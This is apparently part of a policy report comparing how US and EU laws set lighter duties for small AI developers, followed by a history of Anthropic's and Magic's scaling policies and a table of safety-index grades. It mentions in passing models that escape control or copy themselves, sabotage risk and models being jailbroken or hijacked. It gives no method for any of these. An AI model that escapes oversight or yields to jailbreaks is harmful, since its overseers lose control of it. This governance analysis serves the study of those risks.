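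HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build their own agents, has a SOC 2 report and has undergone a penetration test, but HubSpot has not published the test's method or results. Some of these agents can run in the background without anyone approving each action, and HubSpot leaves most safeguards on their behaviour to the customer. A business that buys Breeze therefore learns much more about how HubSpot protects data than about what an agent might do with it.

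A SOC 2 audit covers some of the failures at xAI and DeepSeek. An auditor could test whether DeepSeek's databases required passwords, or whether a second person had approved each change to Grok's instructions. But the auditor checks that somebody approved a change, not whether it was wise, so the instruction to be "politically incorrect" would have passed if two people at xAI had approved it. ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, goes further because it requires a company to assess its AI systems' risks, but it too certifies the company's process and not the model. Testing what the model does requires a separate kind of audit.

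## Laws that set lighter duties for small developers

Few laws require audits of what a model does, and the newest laws on AI models exempt most small labs from nearly everything else. California, New York and the sponsors of a federal bill define "small" by training compute combined with revenue or spending, and none of them counts employees. The European Union uses compute to decide which models need close attention, but uses staff numbers and finances to decide which companies qualify for relief. A well-funded lab of 200 people can therefore fall below California's thresholds and still be too big for European relief.

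### California's SB 53

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it trains or starts to train a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It becomes a large frontier developer if its gross revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that most of the duties apply only to companies above both thresholds.

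| Duty or penalty | Frontier developer with lower revenue | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Publish the results of catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
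| Send the state assessments of risks from the company's own use of its models | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous channel for whistleblowers | No | Yes |
| Fine of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Two published summaries of the law each differ from this table on one row. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* applies the duty to publish risk assessments to every frontier developer, while Singer and Phillips-Robins apply the duty to report incidents only to large ones. The statute's wording supports the table. It lists the risk assessments among the extra duties of large developers, but requires "a frontier developer", whatever its revenue, to report incidents.

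A lab between the two thresholds has lighter duties. For example, a lab with 150 staff, $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP must tell the public which languages the model supports, but not whether anyone tested if it could help with biological weapons. The lab must also report critical incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so.

Thinking Machines Lab could soon be in this position. If each chip in its planned gigawatt of computing draws two kilowatts, including cooling, and performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, together they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two days. No lab would use all its chips for one training run, but even a tenth of them would reach that total in less than a month. The lab's revenue may well take longer to reach $500 million.

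Large developers have considerable freedom too. They must explain in their frameworks how they test for catastrophic risks, protect against them, respond to incidents and secure their models. SB 53 doesn't set a standard for these measures, but it does require companies to follow their own frameworks. xAI reportedly broke its own safety policy with Grok Code Fast 1 in 2025, before the law took effect. A large developer that did the same today with a frontier model could face a fine. The state may have trouble detecting such a breach, however, because the legislature removed a requirement for third-party audits before passing the bill.

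SB 53 also covers only a narrow class of harm. The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, autonomous cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. Neither Grok's sexualised images nor DeepSeek's open database would qualify, even if both companies were above the law's thresholds for developers.

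### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, and it will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a developer doesn't need an office there. It uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million thresholds as California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley.

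The first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer by its spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the legislature replaced this with the revenue test. The change helps lean, well-funded labs most. A company that has spent $300 million on training but has hardly any customers would have had the full duties under the old test, and now has only the lighter ones.

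The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York still gives developers less time than California to report a safety incident, 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Hochul had complained that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The state's Department of Financial Services may now supply the missing detail, as it gets broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department already supervises banks and insurers, so developers may face more detailed demands than those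 in the statute.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would make spending a criterion again. It would set three tiers, all for companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and each tier would add to the duties of the one below. The dollar amounts cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
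|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | A public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A safety framework; a yearly independent audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation, with a report at least every six months |

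Fifty million dollars over three years averages less than $17 million a year, so the large tier would include many companies that California treats as smaller developers. A lab with 200 staff, $100 million in sales and $1.5 billion in spending would need a framework and an auditor within 90 days of qualifying or one year of the bill becoming law, whichever came later. But a company must meet all of a tier's tests to qualify for it, so a lab that had spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the bottom tier.

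Developers in the bottom tier would have to include in their public reports any catastrophic risk assessment they did under their safety framework. But the bill doesn't require them to have a framework, so a small developer could comply by reporting that it had done no assessments. It would still face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to publish a report or disclose an incident. The Commerce Secretary could also temporarily suspend any frontier developer's model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, whatever the company's revenue.

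The bill has some protections against the kind of compliance Delve's critics describe. An auditor and a developer could not hold a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the audit's result, although it would still choose and pay its auditor.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026 and lists no later action. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The thresholds may therefore change, as may the bill's treatment of the states, which matters a great deal to small labs. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, and the Office of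 Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires third-party evaluation, as CSIS notes, unlike the California and New York laws.

If Congress passed that version, a lab that stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP would have no federal duties under the Act, and its home state could do little to impose its own. States could still enforce general laws, including consumer protection laws, as Virginia and Oregon are trying to do with Grok.

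### The European Union's AI Act

The EU begins with duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, however small the company. The European Commission's guidelines normally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. That is a thousandth of California's line. Since 2 August 2025 a provider has had to:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask for
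- give companies that build on the model information about its abilities and limits
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to appoint a representative or prepare either kind of documentation, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance.

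The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU market as a whole. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, including with adversarial prompts, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Releasing the model under an open licence does not exempt the provider from any of these duties. The provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or number of users.

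CSIS concludes that EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any American state law. But the text of the EU's Act, like California's law, doesn't require outside evaluations.

European rules are clearer than American ones about when a lab that modifies another company's model takes on the duties of a developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the lab generally becomes the model's provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act instead add the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. Read literally, this could make a ten-person company a frontier developer after it spends a week adapting another company's very large downloadable model. Legislators probably didn't intend this, but a small lab would need legal advice to be sure of its status.

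### European relief for small firms

The AI Act makes concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises, which are companies with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation and get free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test products under a regulator's supervision. A company that follows the agreed plan in good faith will not receive an administrative fine under the Act for breaches in the sandbox.

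This relief mostly helps companies that make or use AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit, and does less for those that train general-purpose models. Fines are the clearest example. For most breaches concerning high-risk systems, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A startup with a turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined at most €150,000. But a separate article of the Act covers fines on model providers, and the text that the EU adopted in 2024 doesn't include the lower maximum for small companies there. The same startup could in theory be fined €15 million for neglecting its training summary. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be most unlikely to impose that much, but a founder can't know in advance what the fine would be.

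The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, mainly gave companies more time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission also designed it to extend several of the small-firm concessions to "small mid-caps", firms with up to about 750 staff. The postponement did not cover providers of general-purpose models, which the Commission has had the power to fine since 2 August 2026. A small company that sells hiring software has therefore gained more from the Omnibus than a small lab that trains models.

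### A model below every line

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, on which it built R1, to work out where it falls. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. With the usual six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of the American threshold. A lab that released such a model today would have no duties under SB 53, and none under the RAISE Act or the FRONTIER Act if they were in force. In the EU it would need a copyright policy and a training summary. If it kept the weights private, it would also need the two kinds of documentation, and a representative if it had no European office.

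Some older laws would also apply. An existing California law, described at the start of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data if they make their systems available to Californians. This requirement has no compute or revenue threshold. The main part of European privacy law has no such threshold either, so Italy could order DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data when the company had fewer than 200 employees.

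None of these remaining duties would require the lab to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Singer and Phillips-Robins illustrate this with DeepSeek, noting that its models fell below California's threshold even though CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had found them much easier to jailbreak and hijack than similar American models. That is a good reason not to treat a model below the threshold as harmless. It doesn't prove that the threshold is too high, because the danger of a jailbreak depends on what the jailbroken model can do, and a weaker model can do less.

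A lab's duties can depend heavily on which compute threshold a country picks. Inkling's estimated training compute of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is just over the European threshold but roughly a tenth of the American one. On that estimate, the EU would presume that Inkling poses systemic risk, while California would require nothing of the lab under SB 53. If the true figure were 10% lower, the model would fall below the EU's threshold and the lab would avoid the most expensive duties.

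### Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is Europe's best-known developer of large models and the one European politicians most often mention when they worry about burdening startups. By 2025 it had more than 250 employees, too many for the AI Act's small-firm relief. It raised €1.7 billion that September, so its finances almost certainly exceed the limits for the small mid-cap category too. The Act therefore treats it as an ordinary provider of general-purpose models.

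Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, may exceed the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Epoch AI estimated that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the model came out when it did, Mistral would have until August 2027 to comply. Mistral could not rely on the open-source exemption either way, because it released the model's weights under a licence that restricts commercial use.

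Mistral Large 3, from December 2025, has a fully open licence and no such grace period. It uses 41 billion parameters per token, but Mistral did not say at its release how many tokens it had trained on. The model would cross the line at

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 41 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹³

or about 41 trillion tokens. Inkling has the same number of active parameters and took 45 trillion, so it is quite possible that Large 3 is over the line. If it is below, Mistral needs only a copyright policy and a training summary for it. If it is above, Mistral must also document the model in full, test it for systemic risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Outsiders can't work out which set of duties applies without a number that only Mistral has.

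Mistral has formally committed to more than the minimum. In 2025 it signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, including the chapter on safety and security, which commits providers of the riskiest models to write a safety framework and report to the Commission on each model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it had also promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, but it missed that date. Mistral has also published the weights of many of its models, technical notes on their performance, and an unusually detailed study of the carbon emissions and water use of Mistral Large 2. That study contains little information about whether Mistral's models could help an attacker.

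California and New York require less of Mistral. Large 2 used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold in both states' frontier laws. Neither law will require anything of Mistral unless it trains a model that reaches that threshold.

### Where to draw the line

Opponents argue that low thresholds protect incumbents. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in October 2025 that a state "regulatory frenzy" was damaging startups, and accused Anthropic of promoting it for its own benefit. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech" that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models. The firm has invested in both Mistral and Thinking Machines, so it would gain from lighter rules. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, joined other European business leaders in July 2025 in asking the EU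 to pause its AI rules for two years.

Supporters of regulation have partly accepted the case for lighter duties on small developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said in a release from Rep. Obernolte's office that the bill was aimed at a "handful of companies" and "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem". He wants smaller companies to spend their time building technology "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

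How heavy the burden is depends on where the line falls. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, and that one compliance officer costs $300,000 a year:

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Cost of the training run | Compliance officer's cost as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.3 million | $4.6 million | 6.5% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million | 2.2% |
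| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $139 million | 0.2% |

The figure in the first row is close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run. These figures leave out salaries, failed experiments and a lab's other costs, so the real shares are lower. The shares assume only one employee, though, and a proper programme of testing for systemic risks would need several.

Given these numbers, the investors' case against heavy duties is reasonable for models like V3 but poor for models above 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that can spend $139 million on one training run can afford to test the resulting model. It is therefore hard to see the purpose of California's revenue threshold, which exempts companies from testing duties because they have not sold much yet, even though their models may be as capable as those of companies with higher sales.

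A developer's revenue is a poor guide to the catastrophic risks SB 53 addresses. One malicious user can be enough to cause a catastrophe, and if the developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model without adding to the developer's revenue. A revenue test makes more sense for ordinary faults, because a company with little revenue usually has fewer users, so a fault in its model reaches fewer people.

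A compute threshold is better, but it becomes outdated as developers find ways to get the same performance from less computing. Epoch AI has estimated the improvement at roughly threefold a year. At that rate, in about three years a lab could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fixed threshold would then exempt a model as capable as those that legislators thought dangerous enough to regulate. Defenders of a high threshold can reply that the largest labs will have reached those abilities first and published what they found, giving everyone else some warning. The warning would help governments and security teams prepare, but the smaller lab would still have no duty to install the safeguards that its larger rivals had needed.

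It therefore matters who can change the thresholds, and in which direction. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise them, so they could exempt a company that posed little risk but could not include a smaller one that posed a great deal. The EU can designate individual models, which handles that case better but leaves developers less certain of their legal position.

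In California, the Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need updating, but only the legislature can change them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to carry out laws like SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. It describes the law's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for future policy. On that reasoning, exempting small developers has a drawback apart from the risk their models pose, because the state will learn least about the companies with the fewest people checking their work. It will also have little evidence from them when it decides whether the exemption was wise.

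## Anthropic and Magic: small labs that wrote safety rules early

A small lab that the law exempts from safety testing can still write rules for itself. Anthropic published such rules in September 2023, and Magic, a startup that trains coding models, had done the same by August 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on them. Anthropic has also had the most time to learn what burdens its rules impose.

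### Anthropic in 2023

Anthropic was a small lab by headcount, with about 160 staff in mid-2023 according to press reports. But it was already rich, and six days after its safety policy took effect, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021 because they expected AI to become dangerous and wanted to build it more carefully. Its early backers included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had long funded research on AI risk.

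Anthropic also had an unusual legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number it could elect was to grow in stages to a majority of the board. The trust did not elect its first director until 2024, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

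### The first Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage caused directly by a model. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

| Level | What the model can do | Required to train or store it | Required to release it |
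|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, like a chess program | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 (Anthropic's models in 2023) | Gives some dangerous information, but too unreliably to be much use | Tests for signs of ASL-3; protection against opportunistic thieves | A usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests, a published description of the model |
| ASL-3 | Makes catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks do, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided | Security that most criminal groups could not get past | Expert testers try to get catastrophic help from the model and fail; filters watch for misuse |
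| ASL-4 and above | Anthropic would define this before training an ASL-3 model | The same | The same |

Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months, and also each time a model's effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. The tests were supposed to give a warning early enough that effective compute would have to grow another sixfold before the model became dangerous. Suppose a model passes the warning point just after a test. By the next test its effective compute can have grown at most fourfold, which leaves a margin of

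6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

so the model would still need half as much again to reach the danger point. If the real buffer were only threefold, a model could pass that point before anybody tested it.

If a test gave a warning and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. If the warning was a false alarm, staff could write better tests and resume training once the board had approved the change. If it was real, training had to wait until the security measures were ready. If the model had already passed the next level, staff had to lock down its weights immediately, and the chief executive and the head of security would discuss whether to delete them.

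A named employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to make sure staff followed the policy and had to report any failures to the board and the trust every quarter. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval after consultation with the trust. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders, so colleagues would find them hard to ignore, but they also had a great deal to lose if the company fell behind.

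### What the rules cost and changed

Anthropic does not appear to have published how many staff hours the policy took. ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that specialised in testing whether models could operate on their own, helped design it. In October 2024, Anthropic concluded that testing every three months had led teams to prioritise the frequency of tests over their quality.

The ASL-3 safeguards took far more work. Karnofsky (2026), who has worked mainly on the policy since joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025, describes this work in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Engineers had to build filters into the live product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose legitimate requests the filters had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure partners selling Anthropic's models ran the same filters. Much of this depended on busy people in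 other departments, and the policy gave the officer grounds to ask for their time.

Karnofsky believes Anthropic's models would resist jailbreaks less well without something like the policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he worries that focusing on the theft of model weights distracted from routine security. He led the policy's latest rewrite and has an interest in defending it, but these doubts make his account of the benefits more credible.

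Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping someone build chemical or biological weapons was low. So the policy changed how Anthropic released at least one model. Anthropic (2026) lists the safeguards among the policy's successes, but doesn't name any release that the policy delayed.

The public log on Anthropic's policy page (2026) and the policy's own changelog record what became of the 2023 rules:

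| Rule in 2023 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Test at least every three months | Finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months in October 2024 |
| Keep a sixfold safety buffer | Admitted that tests in one area were not designed to establish it, and dropped the figure in October 2024 |
| Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Dropped the rule in March 2025 |
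| Have ASL-3 safeguards ready before release | Activated them in May 2025, eight days after narrowing the security standard to leave out theft by sophisticated insiders |
| Pause if the next level's safeguards are not ready | Dropped the pledge in February 2026 |

Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. Three days hardly matter, few employees could steal a model, and the weapons risk comes mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the model's safeguards. The missing buffer is more serious because the whole testing schedule depended on it. Anthropic said that nobody could yet measure such a buffer with confidence. That is probably true, but it was also true when Anthropic promised the buffer.

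The changes suggest that Anthropic followed a rule if some months of hard engineering were enough to meet it, and otherwise rewrote the rule.

Outsiders can easily follow the revisions because Anthropic publishes every version and marks the changes in most of them. They can't easily check whether staff obeyed a given version, and they know of the 2024 lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, not practice. The paper found many of the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the company had kept them.

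### Why Anthropic dropped the pause pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause pledge "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

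Anthropic's main argument is that if one careful company pauses while its competitors carry on, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

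Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

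The next safeguards would also have been much harder to build than the last, and Anthropic gave up the pledge when it could see that it might soon have to honour it. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. The old policy implied that Anthropic would then have to protect its models from state-backed attackers, and he sees no plausible way to do so in that time without pausing development, potentially for years.

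Williams and Freund also argue that if a company would have to halt once a model is declared to have crossed a threshold, the staff who judge the tests are under pressure not to declare it. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work. It conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. There is no evidence that commercial pressure affected the decision, and Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Version 3 then replaced the threshold with a higher one.

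Critics responded that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely take this view, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

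The 2023 text only partly supports him. It allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that the second version, in October 2024, widened this exception to cover any developer about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic may be right to have changed its mind, but in 2023 it rejected reasoning close to what it now relies on, writing in a footnote that the danger of other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk.

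Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but warmed to it. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic would not have kept, and they point out that version 3 did not weaken any existing safeguard. They also suggest firmer commitments that Anthropic could have made with little burden, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

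In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not treat as binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the chief executive and the officer to approve each report and the decisions that follow from it. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. Since April the trust has been able to demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. At least 200 employees see the complete report, more than Anthropic employed when it wrote the first policy.

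Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe, and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation has arisen. It also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

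Anthropic meets its duties under SB 53 through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy would not necessarily lead to a fine in California.

Competition has kept growing. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was advocating a pause in AI development while racing OpenAI to go public. A company can consistently support a pause for everyone while refusing to pause alone. However, Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause alone, and public shareholders would probably make that harder.

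### Magic's benchmark trigger

Eric Steinberger started Magic in 2022 to automate software engineering as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic’s Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*, a page from Sequoia Capital, a Magic investor. In August 2024 Magic said it had 23 people and 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Freethink's *AI startup Magic is building a “superhuman software engineer”* reports one funding round of more than $100 million, and an undated directory entry on WaytoAGI lists total funding of $515 million.

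Magic was therefore tiny by headcount but not by computing power. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the time needed to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk is

10²⁵ ÷ (8,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.1 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 36 days. Reaching California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about a year.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes Magic's AGI Readiness Policy at length. If a model scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of tests for dangerous abilities, and the planned safeguards, to its policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If the tests are not ready when a model exceeds the threshold, Magic must stop development until they are. The tests must cover cyberattacks, automated AI research and models that copy themselves,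 and possibly biological weapons.

The engineering team runs the benchmarks and must tell the company's leaders and board immediately if a model exceeds the threshold. A designated employee reports to the board every quarter on the latest scores and on progress with the policy. Only the board can approve a higher threshold, with advice from outside experts in security and AI safety.

This is a sensible design for 23 people. Running a benchmark and writing a short report probably takes a few days a quarter, and the more demanding work can wait until a model is good enough to need it. Its weak point is that the engineers who build the model also decide whether it has triggered the rule. METR also leaves Magic off its list of companies that commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, and without that effort a capable model can look harmless.

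There is no public sign that Magic's policy has delayed or changed a release. METR cites it as an example from companies that had not yet trained and deployed a frontier model, so there may have been no release for it to affect. Magic's threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench is no longer a high score. DeepSeek's downloadable R1 reached about 66% in January 2025, and a coding model that could compete today would almost certainly exceed the threshold.

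Magic doesn't appear to have updated its policy. METR's study mentioned the policy in its first edition, in August 2024, and the December 2025 edition still quotes the 50% trigger and Magic's promise to publish its full set of safeguards later. METR's online list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but only a publication entry for Magic. Outsiders cannot tell whether Magic has never trained a model that scores above 50% or has trained one and not followed the rule.

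### Rules and the people who write them

Magic shows that even a lab of two dozen people can write a safety policy, and Anthropic shows that a policy can make a company build safeguards it might otherwise have put off. Neither lab is known to have held back a model because of its rules. Magic's rules have not been publicly tested, and Anthropic removed its most demanding rule before that rule could stop the company. Written rules are therefore poor evidence that a lab will obey them when a competitor is ahead.

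Both companies are also unusual in that their founders set out to build AGI, expected it to be dangerous, and raised enough money to spend some on risks that customers were not asking about. In 2022, before it had any written policy, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for months, partly because it feared starting a race. Its founders' beliefs may therefore explain some of the caution that people attribute to its rules. The founders of a typical startup may not think their product could hurt anyone, and their investors may not fund the work of checking.

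A lab that wants its rules to hold under pressure needs to make them hard for its leaders to change. Anthropic came closer to this than most labs by having trustees with no financial stake, but its board only had to consult them before amending the policy.

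## Does size explain weak oversight? Nine companies' grades and OpenAI's record

xAI and DeepSeek had very few people checking their work, but that doesn't prove that more people would have made either company safer. A fair test would compare labs of different sizes on one scale. The nearest thing to that is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which outside experts graded nine companies. OpenAI, which came second, offers another test, because it has grown from hundreds of staff to thousands since 2022.

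### How the index works

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, especially AI. Its Summer 2026 index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey it sent to each company.

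Seven reviewers, mostly professors of computer science or specialists in AI governance, then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The letters stood for numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

The reviewers relied mostly on companies' own disclosures, and the institute admits it could not verify them. A low grade can therefore mean that a company takes few precautions or that it discloses little about the ones it takes.

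### Scores and headcounts

The institute did not compare its grades with headcounts. Meta and Alibaba publish their headcounts in annual reports, and Z.ai, a Chinese lab formerly called Zhipu, gave its headcount in the prospectus for its share sale. The other companies rarely publish a number, so their entries below are press estimates or orders of magnitude, and the figures are from different dates.

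| Company | Score | Grade | Home | Answered the survey | Headcount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | US | Yes | Thousands (2026) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | US | Yes | Thousands (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | UK, owned by Google | Yes | Thousands (2026) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | US | Yes | About 74,000 in the whole company (December 2024, annual report) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | China | Yes | Under 1,000 (June 2025, prospectus) |
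| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | China | No | About 124,000 in the whole group (March 2025, annual report) |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | US | No | Thousands, about 200 of them technical (2025, Devin Kim) |
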